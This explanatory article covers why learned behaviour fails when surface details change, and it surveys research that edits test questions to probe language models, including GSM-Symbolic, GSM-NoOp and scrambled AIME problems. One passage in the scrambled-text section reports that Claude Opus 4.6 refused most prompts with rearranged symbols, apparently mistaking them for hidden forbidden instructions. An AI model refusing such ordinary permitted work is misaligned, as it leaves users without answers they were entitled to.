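# Why learned behaviour breaks when surface details change: memorised examples and underlying rules

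## Learning examples and learning a rule

In machine learning, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following a programmer's instructions. A developer collects inputs with their correct outputs, such as animal photographs with the animals' names or school problems with their answers. These examples are called training data. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match the correct ones. The developer also wants correct outputs on new inputs, but a program can match every training example without learning the rule that makes the answers right. It may then do well on familiar questions and fail when a name, a number or a background changes.

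A surface detail is a feature of an input that can change without changing how to solve the task, such as the name of the child in a word problem, the layout of a question, or the grass behind a cow in a photo. The underlying structure is the set of relations, or the rule, that determines the right answer whatever the surface details are.

### How developers train and test these systems

Most current systems are neural networks, programs made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has an adjustable strength, called its weight, and training repeatedly changes the weights to reduce errors on the examples. A large language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of text and use to write, translate or answer questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage of training on billions or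 trillions of examples, followed by stages that adapt the result. Fine-tuning, which belongs to those later stages, is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A reasoning model is a language model whose training leads it to write out long intermediate working before it answers. This takes more computation per question and has brought large gains in mathematics and logic puzzles. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so outsiders can run and inspect it.

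Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a standard way of scoring. To test whether a model has done more than memorise its training examples, they usually shuffle the data, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest, called the held-out test data. High accuracy on that data is the usual evidence of generalisation, which *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) defines roughly as carrying knowledge and strategies over from past experience to new experience.

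For decades, researchers required little of a test set except that it differ from the training set, and models improved quickly on such tests. Scores on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, rose from between 60 and 70 to above 90 in less than a year. But Hupkes and colleagues also cite many studies in which models with top scores on held-out data failed on data that researchers had gathered or constructed differently.

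Held-out scores can mislead for two reasons. One is contamination, where test items or close copies of them appear in the training data. This is hard to rule out when the training data is a large part of the internet. The other is shared bias, which affects even a clean split. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that held-out data often contains the same biases as the training data, so a system that exploits those biases scores well on both. The problem appears only under distribution shift, when the data a system is used on differs from the data it learned from.

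### Three pairs from an addition table

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives an example small enough to check by hand. In addition modulo 5, you add two numbers from 0 to 4 in the ordinary way and subtract 5 if the total is 5 or more. There are 25 ordered pairs to add. Suppose the training data contains three of them: (1,2) with answer 3, (1,4) with answer 0 and (3,4) with answer 2.

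A lookup table that stores these three answers makes no errors on the training data, and neither does the rule. They differ on the pair (2,4), for which the table has no entry and the rule gives 1. Zhao considers only these two predictors, but others fit the three pairs equally well. One is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but isn't what makes it right. In the three pairs, a 2 always comes with the answer 3, a 3 always comes with the answer 2, and the pair with neither has the answer 0. Another predictor combines a heuristic with some storage. A heuristic is a partial rule that is right over some range of inputs and gives a wrong answer or none outside it. Ordinary addition is a heuristic here because it is right whenever the total is below 5. A system could use it and store the two training answers it gets wrong.

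| Predictor | Answer to (2,4) | Pairs right, of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with the three training answers | none | 3 |
| Shortcut: 3 if the pair contains a 2; otherwise 2 if it contains a 3; otherwise 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Ordinary addition, with stored answers for (1,4) and (3,4) | 6 | 17 |
| Addition modulo 5 | 1 | 25 |

All four have perfect training accuracy, and so would any other way of filling in the 22 remaining cells. With five possible answers per cell, there are 5²² ways to fill them in, which is more than two quadrillion. The three training pairs don't single out modular addition as the right one, so whatever selects it must come from somewhere else, such as the design of the network or the way training proceeds.

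If the held-out data is a random sample of the other 22 cells, every predictor except the rule will make errors on a large enough sample. But the collected data might contain only the seven pairs on which the shortcut happens to be right: (1,2), (2,1), (1,4), (4,1), (3,4), (4,3) and (0,0). If the same three are used for training and the other four for testing, the shortcut scores 100 percent and the lookup table scores zero. The held-out test can still be used to detect pure memorisation, but not to distinguish the shortcut from the rule.

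In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to the level of guessing because it had learned the positions. A person would have sorted the pictures by shape, but shape, position and even the number of white pixels all fit the training pictures. The researchers note that the intended solution depends on what people want from the system, which the network cannot infer from the data.

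### Two tests of having learned the structure

Since accuracy on similar data may not separate a shortcut from a rule, researchers edit the questions. A deliberate, controlled edit to a test item is a perturbation. Write g(x) for the right answer to a question x, and f(x) for the system's answer. Let s be an edit that leaves the right answer as it was, so that g(s(x)) = g(x), and let c be an edit that changes it, so that g(c(x)) ≠ g(x). A system that has learned the structure should satisfy two conditions:

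Invariance: f(s(x)) = f(x)

Sensitivity: f(c(x)) = g(c(x))

When an edit changes the right answer, the learner's answer should change to match, and otherwise it should stay the same. In the modulo-5 example, swapping the two numbers doesn't change the right answer, and the shortcut passes this test on all 25 pairs because it depends only on which numbers are present. Changing (1,2) to (2,2) moves the right answer from 3 to 4, but the shortcut still gives 3. The shortcut also fails on a less obvious harmless edit. Changing (1,2) to (0,3) keeps the sum the same, but the shortcut's answer switches from 3 to 2. Passing with one kind of harmless edit is therefore weak evidence about the other kinds, and nobody can try them all.

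Ribeiro and colleagues turned both conditions into practical tests for language software and applied them to, among others, Google's commercial service for rating text as positive or negative. Swapping one place name for another in tweets about airlines should not change the rating, but it did in 20.8 percent of cases. Adding a sentence such as "You are lame" should not make the rating more positive, but it did in 34.6 percent of cases. These results are for 2019 software, but both test designs are still in use. In 2026, *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* applied a strict form of the invariance test by placing questions in a little surrounding text that carried no relevant information, and every model it covers failed.

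Invariance alone does little to show that a model has learned a rule, because a program that gives every question the same answer is also perfectly invariant. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for language models that grade other models' output, scores whether a grader's verdict stays the same when its instructions are reworded. A grader that gets every item wrong in the same way under both wordings receives the top score of 1.0. This is intentional, because the benchmark was designed to measure stability separately from correctness.

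Numbers in a word problem need some care, because changing them leaves the method alone but usually changes the answer. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, separate the two effects. One of their problems has Mark with 12 trees in his backyard and planting 13 more. Replace the numbers by 10 and 15 and the answer is still 25, so any change in the model's answer is a failure of invariance. Replace them by 12 and 14 and the answer should move to 26. If r is the model's answer before the edit and r′ its answer afterwards, the measure of unwanted influence is the average, over new numbers n′ with the same result, of a quantity that is 1 when r′ ≠ r and 0 otherwise:

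E[ 1(r′ ≠ r) ], with n′ drawn from the numbers that give the same result

Drawing n′ from all possible numbers gives the total influence instead. A system that had learned the arithmetic would score 0 on the restricted average and close to 1 on the total. Across thirteen GPT-type models, sensitivity to changes in the right answer and steadiness when it stayed the same did not always improve together. Among the models not fine-tuned to follow instructions, larger ones were more sensitive but not reliably steadier. The largest GPT-3 models, which had that fine-tuning, improved sharply on both.

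Another kind of edit changes the rule itself, for example by asking for the sum of 3 and 4 modulo 7 instead of modulo 5. A familiar task with one rule changed is called a counterfactual task.

### Five explanations of an accuracy drop

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 benchmark questions right, but only 80 after researchers change the names and numbers in them. The accuracy drop, the difference between the two scores, is ten percentage points. At least five things could cause it, alone or together.

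1. The model stored the answers. Memorisation means giving the right output for an input because that input, or a near copy, was in the training data. Near copies count because, as *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports in its survey of the theory, language models can piece a memory together from partly overlapping passages. Stored answers should persist when they are no longer right. *LastingBench* (2025) tested for this by rewriting questions about a passage so that they contradicted the originals, and Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, still gave the old answer to 40 percent of the rewritten questions from one benchmark. The passage itself was unchanged, however, so a model that picked out the most prominent fact in it and ignored the exact question would have done the same.

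2. The model used a shortcut, and the edit removed or reversed the cue. Its errors should then follow the cue. In the modulo-5 example, a system that answers 3 to every pair with a 2 in it gives itself away by the pattern of its mistakes.

3. The model has a partial heuristic, and the edit took the question outside its range. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on negation, it misjudged only 2.6 percent of simple cases such as "The food is not poor". With a neutral phrase between the negation and a positive word, as in "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", it misjudged 30.2 percent. It had learned something about negation that was real and incomplete.

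4. The changed question is harder in itself. Longer numbers mean more steps and more chances to slip, even for a system that has the right method. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that a widely cited set of rewritten school problems contained larger numbers than the originals. The check is to compare questions of equal difficulty, or to see whether accuracy also falls for people or models that never met the originals.

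5. The drop comes from chance or formatting. If a model's true accuracy is 85 percent, its scores on two independent sets of 100 questions will differ by ten points or more about one time in twenty. Matching each changed question to its original narrows that margin without closing it. Many models also give different answers to the identical question on different runs, and the designers of *JudgeSense* warn that a raw count of changed answers mixes this noise with the effect of the rewording. Scoring can fail too. A program usually extracts the final answer by looking for a set phrase or the last number in the text, so a correct answer in an unexpected layout may count as wrong.

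The size of the drop in accuracy is not enough to tell these apart. Accuracy can even stay the same when the system fails the invariance test on twenty questions, if ten answers change from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right.

### Storing and computing in the same network

A network can memorise some examples and also learn a rule, as Du, Mondorf and colleagues showed in *Reason to Rote* (2025). They trained a small network on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers and replaced 5 percent of the answers with random wrong ones. One training item was 3012 + 2473 = 7143, where the true sum is 5485. Every digit of a false answer differed from the true digit in the same place, so correct addition could not produce it, and the network could match such items only by memorising them.

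By the end of training, the network gave nearly all the answers it was trained on, both true and false, and was nearly perfect on new sums. After about 4,000 training steps, it gave the true answers to the items with false labels, although those answers appeared nowhere in its training data. It began to give the memorised false answers only after step 5,000, and it still added new numbers correctly. Du and colleagues also found traces of the true sum in the middle layers of the finished network, even on items where it gave the false answer.

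Five percent is a low rate of false labels, and the researchers expect that generalisation would collapse if the rate rose far enough. Networks can also memorise their training items before they learn the rule. This happens in grokking, where accuracy on unseen items jumps long after a network has fitted its training items. The standard example is a small network learning modular addition.

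## Changing the numbers in a school arithmetic test

GSM8K (Grade School Math 8K) is a set of word problems that Cobbe and colleagues published in 2021, with 7,473 for training and 1,319 for testing. Solving them takes only the four basic arithmetic operations. The set became a popular test for language models. Since the questions and answers are public, any later model may have been trained on them.

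In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), most of them at Apple, tested what happens when the details of these questions change. They made templates from 100 of the test questions, generated 50 new versions of each and gave them to 25 language models. They first released the results in October 2024 and argued that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning. Other researchers have since reanalysed the scores, rerun the experiment and tried it on newer models, and the argument now looks a good deal weaker.

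### One question and its template

One of the 100 questions is about Sophie, who gets out toys for her nephew. Shortened, its template reads:

*{name} has {x} building blocks, {y} stuffed animals and {z} stacking rings for her {relative}. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to {total}. How many balls are in the tube?*

| Slot | Original question | Values the template allows |
|---|---|---|
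| name | Sophie | a list of names |
| relative | nephew | nephew, cousin, brother |
| x, building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 |
| y, stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 |
| z, stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 |
| total | 62 | 100 to 500 |
| answer, bouncy balls | 14 | 85 to 200 |

A program fills the slots at random and keeps only combinations in which x, y, z and the answer add up to the total. One possible version has 40 blocks, 25 animals, 30 rings and a total of 215, so the answer is 215 − 95 = 120. The original question uses the same method, with 62 − 48 = 14. The researchers read ten versions of each template themselves and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right.

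Each model saw eight other problems with worked solutions before each question, and wrote out its own working when it answered. The 5,000 new questions form 50 test sets, each with one version of every template. Each model therefore has 50 scores on the new versions but only one on the originals, all out of 100.

### What lowered the scores

Of the 25 models, 22 scored higher on the original questions than their average on the new versions. Gemma2-9b-it, a small open-weight model from Google, fell from 87 to 79.1 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o went from 95 to 94.9 percent. Scores also varied between the 50 sets of new versions, by about 15 points for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

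For six of the models, Mirzadeh and colleagues show the effects of changing names and numbers separately (accuracy in percent):

| Model | Originals | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
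| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |

Changing only the names did no harm, and five of the six models scored slightly higher. This doesn't rule out memorisation, because a memorised answer would still be right after the names changed, though not after the numbers changed. Contamination would cause the drop in the last two columns, and the researchers offered it as one explanation. The drop could also occur if the new numbers were harder to calculate with. Neither explanation accounts for Phi-3-medium, which lost nothing from either change alone but 6.5 points from both together.

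The researchers also removed or added clauses. In one question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that, so an hour costs $31. Without the second rate, it costs $36. With a third rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes, it costs $24, and a further 25 percent discount on bills over $10 makes it $18. On questions at these four levels, from shortest to longest, Gemma2-9b-it scored 84.4, 79.1, 68.1 and 41.8 percent. GPT-4o stayed near 94 percent on the first three and fell to 88.0 on the last, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, showed no decline.

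These extra clauses change the structure of the problem, so we should expect some decline. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will finish four steps without error 81 percent of the time, and eight steps only 66 percent. But arithmetic slips are too rare to explain the whole decline. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations Gemma2-9b-it wrote in its solutions and found that 97.1 percent were correct even on the longest questions. At that rate, a solution would need about 30 equations for the chance of getting them all right to fall to 42 percent. Most of the model's errors on these questions must have come from choosing the wrong calculation.

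The largest drops came from GSM-NoOp, a version in which each question has an extra statement that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini, another early reasoning model, and Meta's Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Compared with the full GSM8K test, accuracy fell by 65.7 percentage points for Phi-3-mini, 32.0 for GPT-4o and 17.5 for o1-preview.

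Mirzadeh and colleagues then replaced the eight worked examples with eight versions of the test question, all without the extra statement. Llama3-8b-instruct barely improved, from 18.6 to 19.6 percent. But Gemma2b, a much weaker model, rose from 4.7 to 48.3 percent, far above its 12.1 percent on ordinary GSM8K. A model that simply copied the steps of the examples and put in the new numbers would ignore the extra statement and answer correctly. Gemma2b may have done something like this, while the stronger models kept acting on the statement, which counts somewhat against the view that they fail because they match patterns.

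The paper nevertheless concludes that the models probably reproduce reasoning steps from their training data, and that their behaviour is closer to sophisticated pattern matching than to logical reasoning. It bases this on the findings that their performance varies between versions of the same question, declines as clauses are added and is sensitive to irrelevant statements.

### How far chance can move a score

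Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each question right. Its score on 100 questions has a standard error, the typical distance between a score and the true accuracy, of

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points.

A model with a 90 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly would score between 84 and 96 about 95 percent of the time, with a standard error of 3 points. A model that always solves 80 of the questions and gets each of the other 20 right half the time also averages 90, but its standard error is 2.2 points. Either model could score 94 on the original questions by luck, then score its average of 90 on the new versions and appear to have lost four points.

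Generating more new versions does not make the score on the originals more certain, because there is still only one set of originals. The *GSM-Symbolic* paper treated that score as exact and tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from it. For Gemma2-9b-it, the 50 scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so their average has a standard error of 3.0/√50, or about 0.4, and the test would count a gap of one point as significant.

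Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, reanalysed the published scores, allowing for chance variation on both the original and new questions. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. "Significantly" means that a gap this large would occur less than 5 percent of the time if there were no real difference. Their test ignores the pairing of each new version with its original, so it can miss real drops. They also pointed out that chance alone should make scores vary between sets of 100 questions. A model with 79 percent accuracy would have a standard deviation of about 4 points, more than the 3.0 that Gemma2-9b-it showed.

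Two of their four significant results are doubtful for another reason. In the original table, Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version both average 25.6 percent on the new versions, although they scored 50 and 33 percent on the originals. Llama3-8b and its instruction-tuned version both average 74.6 percent, after scoring 61 and 74. A copying error seems the most likely explanation. When Długosz and colleagues reran the models, Gemma-7b's score barely dropped (48.0 to 47.7), and Llama3-8b did worse on the new versions instead of better (55.0 to 47.4).

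Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix, accepting that their results are not significant under these statistical assumptions but rejecting the assumptions. They argue that a system with true understanding should solve either the original question and every renamed copy or none of them, rather than having a 90 percent chance of solving a question. Gemma2-9b does not behave this way, even when only the names change.

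This applies the invariance condition to each question separately, and average scores can't show whether a model meets it. But the standard in the reply is very strict, since one careless slip would count as a failure to reason. The researchers concede that people slip too. They say this happens very rarely on questions this easy, but they did not measure how often.

### A baseline for every question

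Długosz and colleagues ran the experiment again on 20 of the original models, all open-weight, and analysed the results with a mixed model. This is a regression that separates the effect of interest from differences between the individual questions. For each language model, they fitted

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·V + u_t

where p is the chance of a correct answer, and V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. The term u_t is the random effect, a separate adjustment for each template t. It is large and positive for a template that the model finds easy and negative for a hard one. An original and its 50 versions share the same u_t, so b measures whether the new versions are harder than the original they came from. Without this term, the analysis would treat 50 versions of Sophie's question as 50 unrelated pieces of evidence. To see how much b depends on which questions happened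 to be in the test, the researchers refitted the equation 2,000 times, each time drawing 100 templates at random with repeats allowed.

Accuracy fell for 19 of the 20 models, and the average change across all 20 was a drop of 5.3 percentage points. The change was statistically significant for eight models. Testing 20 models gives 20 chances of a false positive, and after a correction for this, only the drop for Microsoft's Phi-2 remained significant, from 60.0 to 39.7 percent.

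The other 12 models may also have been affected. Llama3-8b-instruct lost 7.1 points and narrowly missed significance. With 100 originals, a real drop of five points will often go undetected, so the count of eight depends on the size of the test as well as on the models. The re-analysis does show that the scores can't support a claim about every model.

The rerun's accuracies also differed from those in the original study, by up to 22 points on the original questions and 27 on the new versions. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the published model files had changed in the meantime, or that small details of the prompt differed. The copied rows in the original study's table probably account for some of the largest gaps.

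### Larger numbers

The template for Sophie's question can't generate the original, because its total starts at 100 and its answer at 85, while the original values are 62 and 14. Ivanova and colleagues noticed this and estimated how much it might lower accuracy. They measured how often two of the models got plain additions right, and used the results to predict the chance of getting all three additions and subtractions in this question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the chance was 82.1 percent with the template's ranges and 86.6 percent with smaller ranges that include the original values. That gap of 4.5 points is close to the model's whole drop of 5.9 points on the 100 questions. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. The other 99 templates may be less skewed towards larger numbers.

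Długosz and colleagues measured the shift towards larger numbers across all the questions. The share of numbers below any given size differs by at most 12 percentage points between the originals and the new versions. They then scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. Sophie's question contains 31, 8, 9 and 62, which gives 5.1. The version with 40, 25, 30 and 215 gives 6.8. When they added this score to the regression, the difference between originals and new versions stopped being significant for four of the eight models.

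Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered and rejected this objection. They acknowledged that the new questions have more three-digit answers, but found that models such as Gemma2-9b add and subtract numbers of up to four digits almost perfectly. In their data, however, 98.9 percent of the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions were correct on GSM8K, compared with 98.3 percent on the new versions. Over a four-equation solution, that difference would lower accuracy by a little over two percentage points, whereas the measured drop was eight. Larger numbers therefore probably explain part of this model's drop, but not most of it.

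### Different models, different failures

To find out why the eight models with significant drops had failed, the researchers in the same 20-model study rewrote the eight worked examples in four other formats. Two formats used ordinary language, and one of these had headings for the given quantities, the quantity to find and the solution. In the other two, the model wrote a short Python program so that the computer did the arithmetic.

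Phi-2's accuracy still dropped by 8.0 and 17.0 points in the two language formats. With Python, it fell 2.2 points in one format and rose 3.6 in the other, and neither change was significant, so the model's errors seem to have come from arithmetic. Gemma-2b's accuracy fell 10.1 points with the plain rewording but did not fall with the headings, which suggests that the model had been mixing up which number belonged to which object. For Gemma2-9b and Mathstral, the drop was significant only with the original format, and large numbers explained little of it. Długosz and colleagues attribute these two cases to patterns learned from the training data. Llama3-8b did badly on all the questions in the language formats, scoring 21 and 16 percent on the original ones, and often gave no answer. The researchers think that it could not follow an unfamiliar layout and solve the problem at the same time.

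The researchers present these as hypotheses. There is also a selection effect, because they picked the eight models for their large drops in the first format, and some of those drops were probably large by luck. Such drops would tend to shrink in any second test, whatever the format. Phi-2's drop is the least likely to be due to luck, because it was huge, persisted through two changes of format and disappeared only when Python did the sums.

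All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier and are small by current standards, with at most 27 billion weights. Długosz and colleagues left out the four OpenAI models because of cost and access, and they did not rerun the longer questions or GSM-NoOp.

### Why agreement among 25 models proves less than it seems to

Even if few of the drops are individually significant, it may seem telling that nearly all the models scored worse. If each model's result were an independent coin toss, 22 or more of the 25 would score worse about once in 13,000 tries.

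The models are not independent. Ivanova and colleagues note that many are closely related, such as a base model and its instruction-tuned version, or three sizes of the same design. They therefore picked one model from each of seven groups and tested those together. With the largest model from each group, the p-value (the chance of a result at least this strong if there were no real difference) was 0.047, and with the smallest it was 0.078. They call this weak evidence of a real decline.

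Even unrelated models all answered the same 100 originals. If the original version of a question happens to have convenient numbers, it is easier for every model, and all of them will appear to get worse on the new versions. Adding models doesn't average this away. Suppose each model's drop has a standard error of s = 3 points, and the errors of any two models have a correlation of r. The average drop over M models then has a standard error of

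s × √((1 + (M − 1)r) / M).

With 25 independent models (r = 0) this is 0.6 points. With r = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, it is 2.2 points, about as much as with two independent models. Adding original questions would help far more than adding models. Adding models also doesn't remove the effect of anything else the new versions have in common. If they all contain larger numbers, a thousand models could all score lower on them, and this would still not show that any of the models had memorised the originals.

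### Extra statements that might matter

Sampling error can't explain the results on GSM-NoOp, where Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse. The dispute is about whether the added statements were irrelevant.

In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new statements in the style of the three published examples, and 945 were usable. Across all 945, accuracy fell by almost as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5, which is made by a different company from Opus 4.6, then assessed whether each statement might reasonably affect the answer, and classified only 117 as irrelevant. On those, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

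One statement that passed was that four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls, which changes no count. One that failed was that a later review had turned three of a player's three-point baskets into two-pointers, which plausibly changes the score. GPT-4o was also in the original study, and the retest used the version that was current then, so its improvement comes from the choice of statements, not from two years of progress in AI.

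The filter may have removed the statements that mislead language models, because a language model decided which statements were irrelevant. Opus 4.6, as a second judge, accepted 36 percent of the statements, compared with 12 percent for GPT-5.5, and the two often disagreed about individual cases. The drops in accuracy were near zero with either selection, which makes this less of a concern. With 117 questions and 95 percent accuracy, the standard error is about 2 points, so the results could hide a small real drop, but not one close to the original 32 points for GPT-4o.

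The post argues that the models were making a sensible guess, since people rarely mention a number in a school problem without a reason. This seems too generous for the kiwi problem, because small kiwis still count towards the total. Using every number works on most school problems, and the models may have relied on this heuristic in the original GSM-NoOp. Giving the same questions to people would show how misleading the statements are, but neither study did so.

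### Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without code

If arithmetic mistakes cause the drop, it should be smaller for a model that can run code. In May 2026, Kutakh tested this in *Reasoning, Code, or Both* with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. He randomly selected 1,000 of the new versions and paired each with its original. The model attempted each problem in three ways: by written reasoning, by writing one Python program, and by writing and running code one step at a time.

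| Method | Originals | New versions | Drop, in points | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 97.9% | 96.6% | 1.3 | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 1.7 | 31 | 14 |
| Code in steps | 96.4% | 95.0% | 1.4 | 25 | 11 |

The drop was small with all three methods. They did not differ significantly, so using code did not help. With one program, 45 answers changed between right and wrong, for a net loss of 17 correct answers.

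The 1,000 pairs also provide less evidence than 1,000 independent problems would, because they come from the same 100 originals. Each original appears about ten times, and a model that gets it wrong once tends to get it wrong every time. In one problem about a man writing letters to pen pals, the step-by-step method gave the same wrong answer to all eight copies of the original. Another problem, about corn and cannoli, had 11 new versions in the sample. Both code methods failed on nine of them, and written reasoning failed on two. That template alone could account for about half of the gap between 31 and 18 in the table. Its wording is also unclear, because Allan buys 40 fewer corns "than the number of cannolis", which could mean the cannoli he has just bought or all the cannoli he now owns.

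In a third problem, the answer key may be wrong. Pat has a flower bed 111 feet long. Her flowers grow 12 inches wide, and she must leave 1.5 feet between plants. She already has 17 and must buy the rest at $6 each. All three methods consistently gave about $162, but the key gives $342. Kutakh takes this as a sign that the model misunderstood the problem, though he suggests trying it on people to be sure. The model's figure comes from allowing each plant 2.5 feet, one for the flower and 1.5 for the gap. That makes room for 44 plants, of which Pat must buy 27. The key's figure comes from allowing only 1.5 feet per plant, which ignores the width of the flowers, so the model's reading seems better. When a model is right about 97 percent of the time, a few questions like this can make up a large part of its remaining errors.

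Haiku 4.5's training data runs to February 2025, and the GSM-Symbolic questions were public before then, so the model may have seen them too. To avoid this, researchers can use the templates to generate questions with fresh numbers, or write entirely new questions of the same kind, as in the GSM1k test.

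## Other rewritten questions and what current models do with them

Besides changing the numbers, researchers have scrambled the text of questions, replaced real people with invented ones, changed problems so that the original method no longer works, and removed the right answer from the list of options. Current models handle some of these edits much better than others.

### The same problem in scrambled text

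The mildest edits change only the layout. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues reported in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that small formatting choices, such as spacing and separators, could change the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an early open-weight model, by 76 percentage points in the most extreme case.

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made much harsher changes. They took problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, and applied 13 transformations that a short program can undo. The numbers, the logic and the right answer all stay the same. The transformations fall into four groups:

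- Substitutions put "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives, swap words for their opposites, or wrap words in meaningless symbols.
- Mixtures alternate the problem with a second one, line by line, word by word or letter by letter.
- Reversals flip the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the letters within each word.
- Grids lay the text out along a path, such as a zigzag or the edge of a rectangle.

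In one of the grids, the text runs down the first column, up the second, down the third and so on. In a three-row grid, "ADD SEVEN" becomes the rows AEV, DSE and D.N, where the dot marks the space. The prompt explains the transformation and tells the model to restore the text before solving the problem, except in the "not not" case, which needs no explanation.

Average accuracy fell by 3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell much more for open-weight reasoning models, by 53 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron-7B and 47 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, although both did well on the ordinary problems. All the models handled the substitutions fairly well. The open-weight models failed mostly on reversals and grids, and Qwen3's accuracy dropped to zero on some transformations that separate the letters of a word.

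Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52 percent, but for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts with rearranged symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassify scrambled text as an attempt to hide forbidden instructions. A refusal is a failure for a user who wants an answer, but as evidence about the model's mathematical ability it is closer to a missing result, because Claude never attempted the problem.

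The paper concludes that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfitted to the standard layout of text. But a model could also have answered wrongly because it restored the text incorrectly or reached its output limit. Each model could write at most 32,000 tokens (the short chunks of text that language models read and write), and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. Restoring a long problem letter by letter uses many tokens.

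Comparing two grids suggests that restoring the text was a large part of the difficulty. On the 2024 problems, Gemini scored 99 percent and Qwen3 scored 16 percent when the text snaked along the rows, which kept most words intact. When the text snaked along the columns, their scores fell to 65 percent and about 1 percent. The mathematics was identical, so Gemini's 34-point drop must have come from the extra work of reading. Asking the models only to restore the text would measure that difficulty directly.

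In a further experiment, the researchers left the problems unscrambled but put several unrelated ones in a single prompt and scored only the last. All five open-weight models did worse on a problem after solving others first, while the three proprietary models were less affected. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In the models that the researchers inspected, 10 to 16.5 percent of the attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems, though this doesn't prove that it caused the errors. The experiment shows that long working can lower accuracy by itself, so an edit that leads to longer working may cause a drop even if the model has the right method.

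As with the renamed GSM8K questions, good scores here don't rule out memorisation, because the AIME answers are public and the transformations don't change them.

### Real documents with invented names

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reason better about things they already know. They collected the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing the people, places, organisations, dates and numbers, which gave 12,000 fictitious questions to compare with the 1,200 real ones.

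The replacements have to keep the document coherent. If the original reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in the same order, and lifespans must be realistic. An AI system based on Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules. In about 200 hours of work, 15 people checked them and corrected almost half of the questions and answers.

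Some of the questions only require finding a fact in the text, while the others require arithmetic, working with dates, or some other inference. On reasoning questions whose answers change with the replacements, all nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, did significantly worse on the fictitious documents. The largest drop for any model on a single type of question was 15.7 points.

Results for three of the smaller models show how the drop depends on the question (change in percentage points from real to fictitious documents):

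| Model | Reasoning, answer changes | Finding a fact, answer changes | Reasoning, answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −8.1 | −9.3 | −3.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −7.0 | −7.0 | −3.3 |

Tighidet and colleagues take the drops as evidence that familiarity helps models reason. But in these three models, accuracy fell about as much on questions that only require finding a fact. Unfamiliar names may make the text harder to read or copy from, in which case the loss is not specific to reasoning.

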